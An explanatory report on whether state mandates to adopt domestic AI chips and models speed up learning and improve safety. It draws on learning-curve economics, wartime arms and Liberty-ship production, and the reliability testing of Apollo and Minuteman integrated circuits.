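# Mandated Domestic Adoption of AI: Effects on Capability and Safety

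## What adoption mandates are and how learning curves work

A domestic adoption mandate is a state order, quota, funding condition or strong official pressure to use domestically made technology. In artificial intelligence, the technology may be a chip, a model, or a finished product that runs on both. The motives are similar to those behind subsidies, but a mandate pursues them through the customer. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) classified 58 measures that governments took to support their chip industries between 2010 and 2022. Economic growth was a stated goal of 38 of them, international competitiveness of 23, resilience of supply of 10 and national security of 6.

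Suppose a government tells its ministries and public hospitals to replace a foreign AI model with a domestic one that makes more mistakes. They are immediately worse off, while the supplier gains customers, money and user complaints. Does its product then improve faster than it would have without the mandate? Can the state demand safety in return for guaranteeing the sale?

### The instruments and what they act on

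States use five instruments, which differ in how much use they produce. A ban on foreign products shuts out competitors but doesn't require anyone to buy domestic products, so an agency may make do with what it already has. A domestic quota sets a minimum share of purchases. An order to use domestic products goes further than an order to buy them, because a maker learns nothing about how its chips fail if they sit in a storeroom. A funding condition, such as a grant that is paid only if a new data centre runs on domestic chips, reaches companies and local governments that the central government may not be able to command. Informal pressure, such as a call from a regulator, leaves no published text, so outsiders struggle to tell when it happened or how many buyers it influenced.

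The choice of instrument also affects safety. A buyer's leverage to demand safer products depends on a credible threat to buy elsewhere or not at all, and a ban on foreign products removes many of the alternatives.

Mandates act on three layers. The bottom layer is AI chips, which are processors built for training models (building them from data) and for inference (running the finished model). The middle layer is the models, and the top layer is applications, such as a program that drafts letters for a tax office. A mandate that helps one layer can hurt another. For example, a company that has to train its models on slower domestic chips gives the chip maker a demanding customer but ends up with a worse or later model.

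### Wright's law

The hope that forced purchases will speed up progress rests largely on the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as cumulative production rises. Theodore Wright published the classic evidence in 1936, for airframes, and economists also call the relation Wright's law. The idea was older. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, traces its use in military procurement to at least a decade earlier, and notes that Wright was careful not to describe the airframe results as a learning curve. The formula is

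$$c(Z) = c(1)\,Z^{-b}$$

where $Z$ is the number of units ever made, $c(1)$ is the cost of the first one, and $b$ is a constant that differs from product to product. Under this formula every doubling of $Z$ cuts the cost by the same percentage. That percentage is the learning rate, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines as $1 - 2^{-b}$. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to $b = 0.322$, and one of 10% to $b = 0.152$.

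A hypothetical domestic AI chip costs 10,000 dollars after a cumulative output of 1 million units. Two years later, cumulative output would be 3 million units without a mandate and 5 million with one. At a 20% learning rate, the chip would then cost about 7,020 dollars without the mandate and 5,960 with it. Most of the fall in cost would have happened without the mandate. The ratio of the two costs is $(5/3)^{-0.322} \approx 0.85$, so the mandate makes the chip about 15% cheaper than it would otherwise have been. At a 10% learning rate, it makes the chip about 7.5% cheaper.

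Only the ratio of the totals matters. If the same 2 million units were added to a product that would have reached 50 million, the gain at a 20% rate would be little more than 1%. Mandates therefore help new products most. The gain also depends on additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the mandate. If half of those 2 million extra chips went to customers who would have bought them anyway, the 15% gain would fall to about 7%.

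### Learning rates in chip factories

The 20% is based on *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which studied quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 and found learning rates that averaged 20%. Experience lowers costs by reducing the share of faulty chips. Chip making demands extreme precision and cleanliness, and early in a product's life as much as 90% of the output can be faulty. With experience, the failure rate can drop below 10%. If the cost of processing a batch stayed the same, that change alone would divide the cost of a working chip by nine.

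For chips other than memory, Goldberg and colleagues estimated very different learning rates depending on whose experience they counted. They used 17,089 survey responses from firms that ordered chips between 2004 and 2019 from foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. When they counted only a foundry's past output of the same technology, the learning rate was 4.5%. It rose to 12% when they added the foundry's other technologies, and to 22% when they added foundries abroad. In the worked example, a learning rate of 4.5% would make the mandate worth only about 3%.

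The 22% estimate depends on experience gained abroad, which a domestic mandate does not increase, so using it instead would overstate the price drop, at 17%. A foundry learns about seven times as much from a unit it makes itself as from one made in another country, but all the other foundries together often make more than seven times as many units as it does. If foreign output is seven times the domestic 3 million, it counts as roughly another 3 million units of experience. The mandate then raises the total from 6 million to 8 million, and the chip becomes about 10% cheaper.

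If export controls removed the foreign experience, the foundry would have 5 million units of experience with the mandate, less than the 6 million it would have had with foreign contacts and no mandate. Its chips would cost about 7% more. This exaggerates the loss, since a real foundry keeps what it has already learned from abroad. Still, Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States whose chip industry developed without substantial foreign technology, and they stress that firms can choose to withhold their technology.

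Volume may also be the wrong measure of learning. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work to raise the share of usable chips, not to volume as such. A supplier with guaranteed orders could skip that work. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that experience depreciates over time and only partly transfers to the next model. The evidence on transfer between generations of chips is mixed. Irwin and Klenow found even weak transfer in only two of their seven cases, whereas the jump from 4.5% to 12% in the later study suggests that foundries do learn across technologies. Transfer matters a good deal for a mandate because the chip that agencies have to buy this year may be obsolete by the time its maker has mastered it.

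### Fifteen per cent against the pace of AI

A 15% fall in cost is small compared with the recent fall in AI costs. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 15% fall takes a little over three weeks. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

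So two years of mandated buying would seem to bring progress forward by three weeks. This comparison is rough because the cost of making chips is only one input to the price of an AI answer, and the 13-fold figure also includes better models, better software and fiercer competition. A comparison with chips alone is fairer. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices fall six times as fast as the price of computing. If that compares continuous rates of decline, computing gets about a third cheaper each year, and a 15% reduction equals four to five months of progress.

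The 13-fold figure also depends on how prices are measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from 21,024 posted prices and found a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which is roughly a halving. At that rate, a 15% fall takes about twelve weeks. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens (the fragments of text by which sellers charge), which offset the lower price per token.

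Finally, a country that cannot buy foreign chips does not get the whole trend. It can still use published methods and better software, but it has to supply the hardware gains itself. The gap can be wide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate for a data centre in Inner Mongolia that the Chinese company Huawei runs on its own Ascend chips. It has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, though this compares two sites, not two countries. For a buyer without access to foreign chips, a 15% cheaper domestic chip is worth more than three weeks of a trend that only partly benefits it.

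### Why a falling curve does not prove that demand did it

This arithmetic assumes that production causes costs to fall. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains why plotting cost against cumulative output cannot establish that.

One is reverse causality. When a product gets cheaper people buy more of it, so falling costs raise production as well as the other way round. Another is omitted causes: costs also fall because of research elsewhere, new machinery or ideas from other industries. Lafond and colleagues cite work showing that many technologies improve significantly before commercial production even begins, when there is no output to learn from. They write the cost as

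$$c_t = c_0\,Z_t^{-b}\,e^{-at}$$

where $a$ is the time trend, the improvement that would have come with time whatever the firm produced.

The plain curve can mislead badly, as an invented case shows. Suppose the maker learns nothing from production, so that $b = 0$, while outside research lowers the cost by 10% a year. Suppose also that demand grows by 20% a year on its own, and by a further 1% for every 1% fall in price. Output then grows by about 30% a year, and cumulative output soon grows at the same rate. A plot of cost against cumulative output on logarithmic scales is a straight line with a slope of one third, which looks like a learning rate of 21%. An official who trusted the chart would expect the mandate in the worked example to make the chip about 16% cheaper, but the mandate would not lower the cost at all.

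Estimating the effects of experience and time together often fails to separate them, because the two rise together. Cumulative output is a sum over many years, so it smooths out changes in yearly production. If a firm has made a million units and normally makes 300,000 a year, a year at half speed leaves the total only 12% lower than a normal year would. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when output grows at a fairly steady rate, cumulative output is hard to tell apart from a simple time trend, and forecasts based on either are similar. Lafond and colleagues also report that in studies of renewable energy, adding a time trend sometimes greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience.

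The effect of experience is easier to separate from the time trend when production jumps, and later drops, for reasons unrelated to cost. American arms production in the Second World War comes close to such a case, and Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs there about equally to experience and to the time trend. A sudden mandate could in principle serve as a similar experiment, but governments choose which products to back, and they may well choose those that were about to improve anyway.

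### From adoption to capability

Unit cost is also distinct from capability, though lower costs can improve capability. If a chip becomes 15% cheaper, a fixed budget buys about 18% more computing power, which helps a developer train and run better models. Adoption can lead to more capable AI in at least three other ways.

In AI, learning by doing, or improvement through production experience, applies mainly to chips. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and developers learn nothing about making models by copying them.

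Debugging by users, or learning by using, can work at every layer. A hospital that runs a domestic model all day will hit faults that the developer's tests missed, and fixing them helps every other customer. This requires users to report faults and the supplier to be motivated to fix them, and a supplier has less reason to do so if its customers cannot leave. Learning this way is also inherently risky, because a fault has to occur before anyone can fix it, and in a hospital it may first occur during a patient's care.

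Usage data matter most for models and applications. Records of what people asked and which answers they corrected can be used for further training if the contract and privacy law allow it. Some of the best evidence on access to government data comes from firms that sold facial recognition software to the Chinese police.

Revenue for research is probably the least visible channel and may be a large one. Guaranteed sales provide money to pay engineers, and the prospect of large volumes makes it worth paying them to improve the process. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of the chemical industry in which output and cost were most tightly linked for products that had their own research projects. In that case demand does cause progress, but through research. A government that wanted only this effect could fund the research directly without making its hospitals use the weaker product, but it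 would then get no user reports.

### The infant-industry argument

Economists have argued about this bargain for two centuries as infant-industry protection, which shields a young domestic industry from mature foreign rivals until it has learned enough to compete. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) traces the argument to Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List and sets out the two tests economists apply to it. John Stuart Mill's test is that protection must be temporary and the industry must become viable without it. Charles Bastable added that the total benefits must exceed the total costs of protection. There must also be a reason why private investors would not pay for the learning themselves. Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, gives the usual reason, which is that the initial outlay may repay the community as a whole but not the people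 who made it, for instance because rivals pick up the knowledge for free.

Bastable's test is demanding. If each of the 2 million extra chips in the example leaves its buyer 2,000 dollars worse off than a foreign chip would have, the mandate costs 4 billion dollars. At a 20% learning rate, it saves about 1,060 dollars on the next chip, but the saving shrinks as production continues because a head start of 2 million units matters less as total output grows. The industry has to make nearly 9 million more chips before the savings cover the cost, or more than 21 million at a 10% learning rate. Interest would push both figures higher. Melitz warns that the test is hard to apply in practice because costs and benefits both change as the industry learns.

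A steep learning curve is not enough to justify government support. If a firm keeps the benefits of its own learning, it already has a reason to sell cheaply now to gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's foundries would have charged about 9% more if they had ignored this incentive. Support then adds nothing unless there is another problem, such as a dangerous dependence on a few foreign suppliers. National security arguments for mandates rest on problems of this kind, and they can hold even where the learning argument fails.

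Melitz finds that an import quota usually works better than a tariff because the protection it gives fades automatically as the domestic product improves. Officials have to keep lowering a tariff or subsidy themselves, and they may not know how fast the industry is learning. The protection from a complete ban on foreign products does not fade, because domestic suppliers keep the whole market whether or not their products improve.

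## American arms production in the Second World War

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the orders went to domestic factories. This build-up comes closer than any other large case to a clean test of whether state demand lowers costs. The government chose what to buy largely according to the needs of battle, so reverse causality, in which lower costs lead to larger orders, is much less of a problem than usual. Lafond and colleagues quote a War Department board that reviewed the buying programmes in 1943: "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 officials had cut the list to three and dropped price.

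Orders also rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate over time. However, the war provides evidence only about the effect of demand. The armed forces were generally not giving up better foreign products to buy American ones, so the case shows little about what buyers lose under a mandate.

### Separating experience from time

Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. Yet the labour hours per car kept falling, more or less continuously, until the run ended in June 1945 with 3,773 built. If high monthly output had kept hours low, they should have risen when output shrank. The decline must have come from something that accumulates, either experience or time.

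To separate the two, Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime records. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, 124 of them for aircraft, 23 from Ford's archives and five for ships. The next pairs production figures with an early and a late unit cost for 523 products, from bombers to clothing. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The broadest tracks prices in War Department contracts from January 1942 to August 1945.

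They took the cost formula that combines experience with a time trend and looked at changes from one month to the next:

$$\Delta \log c_t = -a - b\,\Delta \log Z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The regression models the monthly percentage change in cost as a constant time trend, plus a multiple of the percentage change in cumulative output, plus noise. In the labour records, cumulative output grew by about 20% in an average month and hours per unit fell by about 6.6%. The regression attributes 2.2 points of that fall to the time trend and the other 4.4 to experience (20% growth multiplied by an estimated $b$ of 0.217). For the 523 products, which have only two cost figures each, the regression uses the change between the two dates.

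| Records | Average monthly fall in cost | Learning rate, allowing for the time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

In the 2022 journal version, Lafond and colleagues still conclude that experience and the time trend mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Experience therefore lowered costs, but by less than a simple learning curve implies. A simple curve fitted to the labour records gives a learning rate of 20%, the same as Wright's, compared with 14% in the table. In the previous section, a 20% rate meant that the mandate would cut the price of the hypothetical AI chip by 15%. At the wartime rates, the cut would be about 10% using the rate for labour hours, 5% using the rate for contract prices, or 3% using the rate for unit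 costs.

The last two figures better indicate how much a buyer saves. Labour hours fell fastest partly because aircraft, which improved quickly, dominate those records. Machines may also have replaced workers, which would have reduced hours but raised equipment costs.

### How firm the estimates are

The labour results hold up under most of the checks, though the effect of experience halves when the regression uses the previous month's cumulative output instead of the current month's. The contract price results are fragile. The main regression has only seven series, and the effect of experience narrowly misses statistical significance once the time trend is included. The effect vanishes if each branch of the army has its own time trend.

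Another weakness is that the researchers had to estimate how much production experience factories had before the war. The *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) divides the 62,401 aircraft built before the war by the 296,429 built during it, and so credits every aircraft model with prior experience equal to 21% of its wartime output. If all such estimates were twenty times too high, the time trend would explain the entire fall in contract prices. The researchers consider a systematic error of more than a factor of five highly unlikely.

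Price trends also differed widely between products. The army's Quartermaster branch bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices rose during the war, and the main regression leaves these goods out. American firms had made them in large quantities for decades, so wartime orders added relatively little to their experience. Lafond and colleagues conclude that before a government pays to stimulate demand for a product, it should check whether that product has become cheaper with experience in the past.

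In the labour records, the time trend alone would cut hours by more than a fifth each year. Some of that pace probably came from research and new factories that the war prompted, so the trend's share doesn't show what would have happened without the war. The researchers had no monthly figures for research on each product. Federal research grew very fast during the war, and if it lowered costs, part of its effect may appear in both the experience and time estimates. The regression separates factors that rose with a product's own output from those that rose over time, but it doesn't identify what people in the factories did to lower costs.

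### Aircraft plants under pressure

Military strategy determined how many bombers the country needed, but officials chose which plants would build them, and they may well have chosen the plants that were improving fastest. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found signs of this. Production lines with more accumulated experience had already been more productive over the preceding twelve months. A comparison between plants would therefore attribute gains to experience even though they came before it.

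The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, which make up 204 production lines. To find changes in demand unrelated to a line's own efficiency, Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted each line's orders from the output of all the other lines making the same type. When commanders learned in 1943 that bombers needed fighter escorts, for example, orders rose for fighter lines across the country, however well each was run. The regressions compare the change in productivity on such lines with the change on lines whose type of aircraft was less in demand.

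A 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was similar when Ilzetzki measured output against labour and factory space together and allowed for longer running hours. It also remained after he controlled for investment in equipment, so new machinery does not explain it. But its size depends heavily on the method. The online appendix to the 2024 version of *Learning by Necessity* reports a plain regression that gives at most about a tenth of a percent. This estimate may be lower because manpower officials tried to steer orders towards places with spare workers, where plants may have been less productive.

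The gains were largest in plants that were already busy. Ilzetzki split the plants by how intensively they used their buildings at the start of the war, measured by the number and size of their shifts. After the same rise in demand, the busier half gained 60% more in output per hour than the less busy half, and about twice as much in output per unit of labour and capital combined. A plant that already runs day and night can't meet new orders by adding a shift, as a plant with idle capacity can, so it has to find a better way to work and has more to gain from investing in one.

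Before the war, workers built aircraft largely by hand to each customer's specifications, because orders were too small and erratic to justify a production line. During the war, the companies moved to standard parts and assembly lines, sometimes with managers hired from car makers. News stories and annual reports provide what Ilzetzki calls suggestive evidence that high demand led plants to adopt these methods only where capacity was tight. Plants with tight capacity also moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a surge in demand, while plants with more slack did not. Absenteeism rose less in plants where employees already worked long hours, apparently because managers there made more effort to retain workers.

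However, busy plants were older on average than slack ones and may have differed in other ways. The gap between busy and slack plants remains when Ilzetzki controls for age, but in that test the instrument, the output of the other lines, predicts demand only weakly. Its F-statistic, a measure of predictive strength, is 3, whereas economists usually want at least 10. The tight-capacity result is plausible, and several measures of labour shortage support it, but it is less certain than the average effect.

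The finding suggests that a mandate's extra orders help a supplier most when it is struggling to meet demand. If a chip maker has unused production lines, a guaranteed market may only put them to use.

During the war, every aircraft manufacturer filed monthly reports with the government on the hours that went into its planes, and officials audited them frequently. Most aircraft contracts repaid the manufacturer's costs plus a fixed fee, which gave it little direct reason to economise. According to Lafond and colleagues, the government used Wright's law to negotiate prices and reopened contracts once it knew the actual costs, saving about 3 billion dollars across 118,000 contracts. A state that orders its agencies to buy domestic AI products without collecting comparable data gives up much of this control over what it pays.

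### Experience, scale or new machinery

The two studies disagree about what made plants more productive. In the three sets of records that Lafond and colleagues used, monthly output has a negligible effect once the regression includes experience and time. Ilzetzki finds instead that experience has only a very short-lived effect on output per hour after controlling for current production. Ilzetzki does not take this to refute learning by doing, because current and cumulative output move together so closely that they are hard to separate.

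The disagreement affects how long a mandate should last. If experience lowers costs, the benefit of a burst of buying remains after orders fall, but if costs fall because of the pressure of high current demand, progress may stop once demand drops.

The M-20 fits the first account, and Boeing's B-17 bomber fits the second. Mishina's 1999 study of the B-17 plant in Seattle controlled for capital per worker. It found that productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled production down, and Mishina rejected cumulative output as the source of the savings. Lafond and colleagues say that this result does not generalise to their much larger set of products. Evidence from one plant cannot overturn the evidence from 152 series, but it is a reason not to assume that every factory follows the same curve.

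Liberty ships are a harder case for the learning argument. These were standard cargo ships of about 7,000 tons, with hulls that were welded instead of riveted. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 of them over four years, by far the largest production run of any class of ship, according to a 1999 draft by Thompson. Labour hours per ship fell steeply, and economists long treated the programme as a textbook example of learning by doing.

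*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) uses investment data from the National Archives that earlier researchers lacked. Adding these data to the regression markedly changes the estimated rate of learning. Yards had bought cranes, welding equipment and buildings while they gained experience, and earlier estimates had attributed the gains from this investment to experience. The 1997 version of the paper attributes virtually all of the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to a combination of more capital, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of capacity. The published abstract says only that the learning estimates are sensitive to the capital data.

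Demand probably still helped lower the hours per ship, because the yards would hardly have bought the equipment without the orders. But a government could have obtained part of the same gain by paying for equipment directly, and the saving in labour overstates the saving in total cost. In a new chip industry, where factories and machinery are a large part of the cost, mistaking gains from investment for gains from learning could be expensive.

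The gains in arms plants came with losses elsewhere. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports that output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing as a whole fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, which cites Field's work, attributes the fall mainly to sudden, radical and temporary changes in what factories made. A firm that switches from sewing machines to guns has to learn to make an unfamiliar product and stops using what it knew about the old one. The wartime learning curves describe only how fast production improved after the switch. A mandate that makes thousands of offices rewrite their software for a new chip also causes losses from switching, which the chip's own learning curve leaves out.

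### Frozen designs and changing ones

Much of the wartime learning took place on designs that hardly changed. Boeing's B-17 had gone through several versions since 1934, but its makers froze the main design at the B-17E, after building only 134 of the 6,981 aircraft that Mishina counted. Later changes were mostly small adjustments for new weapons. The armed forces made this possible by accepting standard aircraft from the factories and sending them to separate centres for modification. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of design changes limits how far their results apply to industries that make one design after another.

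AI is such an industry, since each generation of chips has a different circuit and often a different manufacturing process. Suppose that when a new generation arrives, the maker in the earlier example has produced 5 million chips with the mandate, rather than 3 million without it, and that it then produces 3 million of the new chips in either case. At a learning rate of 14%, the mandate makes the new chip about 6% cheaper if all the old experience still counts, and 3% cheaper if only 30% of it does. If none of it counts, the extra experience doesn't lower the new chip's cost.

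*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) estimated that shipyards lost the benefit of past experience much more slowly than earlier studies had found, and possibly not at all. If that is right, worker turnover did not erase what a yard had learned about building a ship whose design stayed the same. For AI chips, frequent redesign may be a larger threat to accumulated experience than turnover.

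Freezing an AI chip's design for several years would preserve more of the learning but leave users with old hardware while rivals moved on. Keeping some parts stable could be a reasonable compromise. Software tools, connections between chips and testing methods can all carry over when the processor changes, so knowledge about them would keep its value. Wartime manufacturers made a standard product and adapted it afterwards, and AI developers can do something roughly similar by training a model once and then adjusting it for a particular ministry or hospital.

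Ilzetzki's finding about pressure may apply to models as well as chips, because it concerns how managers respond when their existing methods cannot meet demand and depends less on repeating the same design. A model developer short of computing power has a similar reason to make its software more efficient. However, no one has shown that the wartime figures apply to model developers, who can also respond to a shortage by limiting use or lowering the quality of their service.

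### Fractured hulls

The Liberty yards sacrificed some quality for speed. A US Navy board reported in 1946 that about 970 of roughly 4,700 welded merchant ships, including types other than Liberty ships, had developed fractures. Some vessels broke in two, and the fractures led to the loss of eight ships and 26 lives.

The board blamed notches in the structure combined with steel that became brittle at the temperatures in which the ships sailed. The Liberty ship's square hatch corners concentrated stress, and a crack that started there could run a long way through the welded hull because there was no riveted seam to stop it. Engineers later rounded the corners and added riveted strips to stop cracks, an example of learning by using that depended on failures at sea.

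Haste in the yards was therefore not the only cause. A ship built slowly from the same steel to the same drawings could also have cracked. But Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures, and found that quality at Calship declined as output per worker rose. The 2001 article concludes that the yards achieved part of their measured productivity gains at the expense of quality. Part of what looked like learning was therefore a change in the product, since the ships built in fewer hours were more likely to crack.

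A mandate for AI can create the same false impression of progress. If officials judge a supplier by how many systems it installs or how cheaply it answers a question, the supplier can improve its figures by testing less. Wartime procurement records contain detailed monthly data on hours and output, but Thompson had to reconstruct the ships' quality from archives half a century later. An agency that wants to know whether its AI supplier is improving would have to record serious errors alongside costs from the start.

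Standardisation made the ships quick to build, but it also repeated the same faulty hatch corners on hull after hull. An AI model used across government offices would have the same faults in all of them. Developers can correct software much faster than engineers could refit a fleet, provided someone finds the fault and users install the correction. But a fault in a chip's circuitry may be impossible to remove without replacing the chip.

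The acceptable level of risk also depends on the alternative. In 1942 the Allies were losing cargo ships to submarines and needed replacements urgently, so a ship with a small chance of breaking was better than no ship. A hospital that must switch to a domestic AI model can usually rely on the foreign model or its existing staff while the domestic model is tested further.

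## Integrated circuits for American missiles and spacecraft

The Liberty shipyards gained some of their speed by sacrificing quality. Two American purchases in the early 1960s combined fast learning with an unusually strict quality requirement. The Air Force needed a guidance computer for its Minuteman II nuclear missile, and NASA needed one for the Apollo spacecraft. Both chose the integrated circuit, a single piece of semiconductor that holds several transistors and their connections, when almost nobody else would buy it.

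### A component with one customer

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working circuit made entirely of semiconductor material in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor saw how to manufacture it commercially. Private buyers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chip maker, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers, as Slomovic recounts in *Anteing Up* (1988). NASA announced in 1962 that its prototype Apollo computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon followed. That autumn Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom circuits for the Minuteman missile. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of integrated circuits.

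Slomovic reproduces sales figures from a 1971 study by John Tilton, who had to estimate the federal figures for the first three years. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Year | Federal share | Total sales, $ million | Federal purchases, $ million | Other purchases, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 41 | 35 | 6 |
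| 1965 | 72% | 79 | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 148 | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 228 | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 312 | 115 | 197 |

Chip prices fell sharply over the same period. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the writer Fred Kaplan's figures of 32 dollars in 1961 and 1.25 dollars in 1971, a fall of about 28% a year. A November 1965 trade article, reproduced in RF Cafe's *Integrated Circuit Industry*, put the average price at 20 dollars in 1963 and forecast 1 dollar by 1970.

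Popular accounts tend to give Apollo too much of the credit. FedTech repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60% of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s, and also reports that Fairchild shipped about 100,000 for Apollo in 1964. At 20 dollars each, those would have cost 2 million dollars, or 5% of American integrated circuit sales that year. Fairchild was a major supplier, though not the only one, so the 60% figure is hard to believe.

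American companies led the world in integrated circuits, so neither purchase protected an American product from a better foreign one. The alternative was to wire together individual transistors. These had become quite reliable by 1960, but a system with thousands of them still failed too often, and many of the failures occurred in the connections between parts. Integrated circuits removed many of those connections and also saved weight, which mattered a great deal in a missile or a spacecraft. The Air Force and NASA took a technical risk to get lighter, more reliable systems than they could otherwise have had. Like the wartime arms orders, these purchases are therefore good evidence about the effects of early demand, but much weaker evidence about the effects of compulsion.

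The government also paid generously. In the mid and late 1950s the armed forces had paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did. According to Slomovic, the contracts also helped suppliers through payments during development, detailed feedback from users, and second-sourcing, a policy under which another company learned to make the same part. Second-sourcing protected the buyer against a supplier's failure and spread knowledge through the industry.

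### What suppliers had to prove

Minuteman missiles had to be ready to launch at the first sign of attack. Because their gyroscopes took hours to warm up, much of the electronics had to run continuously in underground silos, possibly for years. Autonetics, which built the guidance system, set out to make parts about 100 times as reliable as existing ones (*Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program*, Electronic Design, 1960). It planned to station its own specialists in every component manufacturer's plant to observe procedures. This reliability programme predated Minuteman II, which used integrated circuits.

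NASA wanted a 99.8% chance that the Apollo computer would work throughout a mission. An early estimate by its designers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fell well short of that, even with fairly optimistic failure rates for the parts. Duplicate circuits would have been too heavy and used too much space and power, according to Hall (1972), so the parts themselves had to become more reliable.

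The designers built all of the computer's logic from one simple circuit, a three-input NOR gate, which outputs a signal only when none of its inputs has one. The first version of the computer needed 4,103 of them. Standardisation allowed large orders, and because the gate was simple, several companies could make interchangeable copies and engineers could diagnose faults quickly. But by standardising, the designers may have given up some resistance to electrical noise, and they complained constantly about similar limits on other components.

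*A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965) describes how a company became a supplier. The MIT engineers tested the company's early chips, worked out why some had failed and sent their findings to the company, which tried to correct the faults. They repeated this until the most obvious problems were gone. Formal tests followed, at the extremes of the conditions the chips would meet in use and somewhat beyond them. The chips for these tests had to be made by exactly the same process as the production chips. Companies that passed went onto a list of qualified suppliers.

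Even then, every chip meant for flight had to be tested. The military usually tested a sample from each lot, but Hall's team found that a small sample could not guarantee the failure rate Apollo needed. Each chip went through inspection, temperature changes, a centrifuge and 168 hours of operation, with three rounds of electrical tests along the way. Engineers then analysed the chips that had failed.

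The tests reliably caught some defects, but only occasionally caught others that appeared only after long use. If the failed chips in a lot had too many defects of this second kind, the engineers rejected the whole lot, because the chips that had passed probably had the same defect. Only NASA could waive this rule, and the waiver had to accompany the computer. Each approved lot needed a report with its complete history. The engineers kept the failed chips and the test data so they could trace later failures to their origin.

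Suppliers differed enormously, as the figures below for October 1964 show. The failure rates are upper limits at 90% confidence, so the true rates were probably lower.

| Supplier | Failed before qualification | Failed screening | Failure rate in use, per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| B | 26% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| C | 58% | 5.0% | 1.8% |

At supplier C's rate, a computer with 4,103 gates could have failed as often as every 14 hours. By September 1965, the upper limit on the failure rate of supplier A's chips had fallen to 0.0015%, or no more than one failure in about 22 months of continuous operation for the same computer. Hall said such rates were lower than any achieved before.

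That last improvement came from running the same chips for many more hours with only one failure. This made the engineers surer of how good the chips were, but the chips themselves had not improved. Suppliers B and C did not improve at all. These figures show that strict testing identified the good supplier, but they provide little evidence of how fast any supplier learned.

An interruption in orders provides better evidence of learning. MIT bought no gates between June and October 1964, and the manufacturer shut down the production line. When production resumed, several lots had unstable failure rates. Customers quickly reported the problems, and the number of serious failures in screening fell. The manufacturer had apparently lost some of its skill within months, and the testing helped it recover. This supports the finding of *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*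 that chip makers learn through deliberate work on faults. If a mandate produces one large order and then a gap, manufacturers could lose some of the skill that the order paid for.

The requirements also do not appear to have delayed the programme much, judging by the dates. A prototype was running in July 1963, and 14 computers of the first version were in use by September 1965. In 1972, Hall reported that the computers had failed considerably less often than the original estimates implied, even though the number of components had grown. There was no comparable computer without the testing regime, so nobody can say how much the testing contributed to the low failure rate.

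An AI developer can copy a model exactly, so the closest equivalent to a production lot of chips is a version of a model. Applying Apollo's rules to AI would mean testing the version that users will run, retesting after every update, and withdrawing a version if its failures suggest there will be more of a kind that tests usually miss.

### After the government stopped being the main customer

Suppliers sold some military devices directly to civilian customers, but Slomovic found that they more often used their experience of military production to design commercial circuits. They apparently did not carry the full military testing regime over into civilian production. Slomovic names the stringent reliability programme as one of the reasons commercial manufacturers later became reluctant to make chips for the military.

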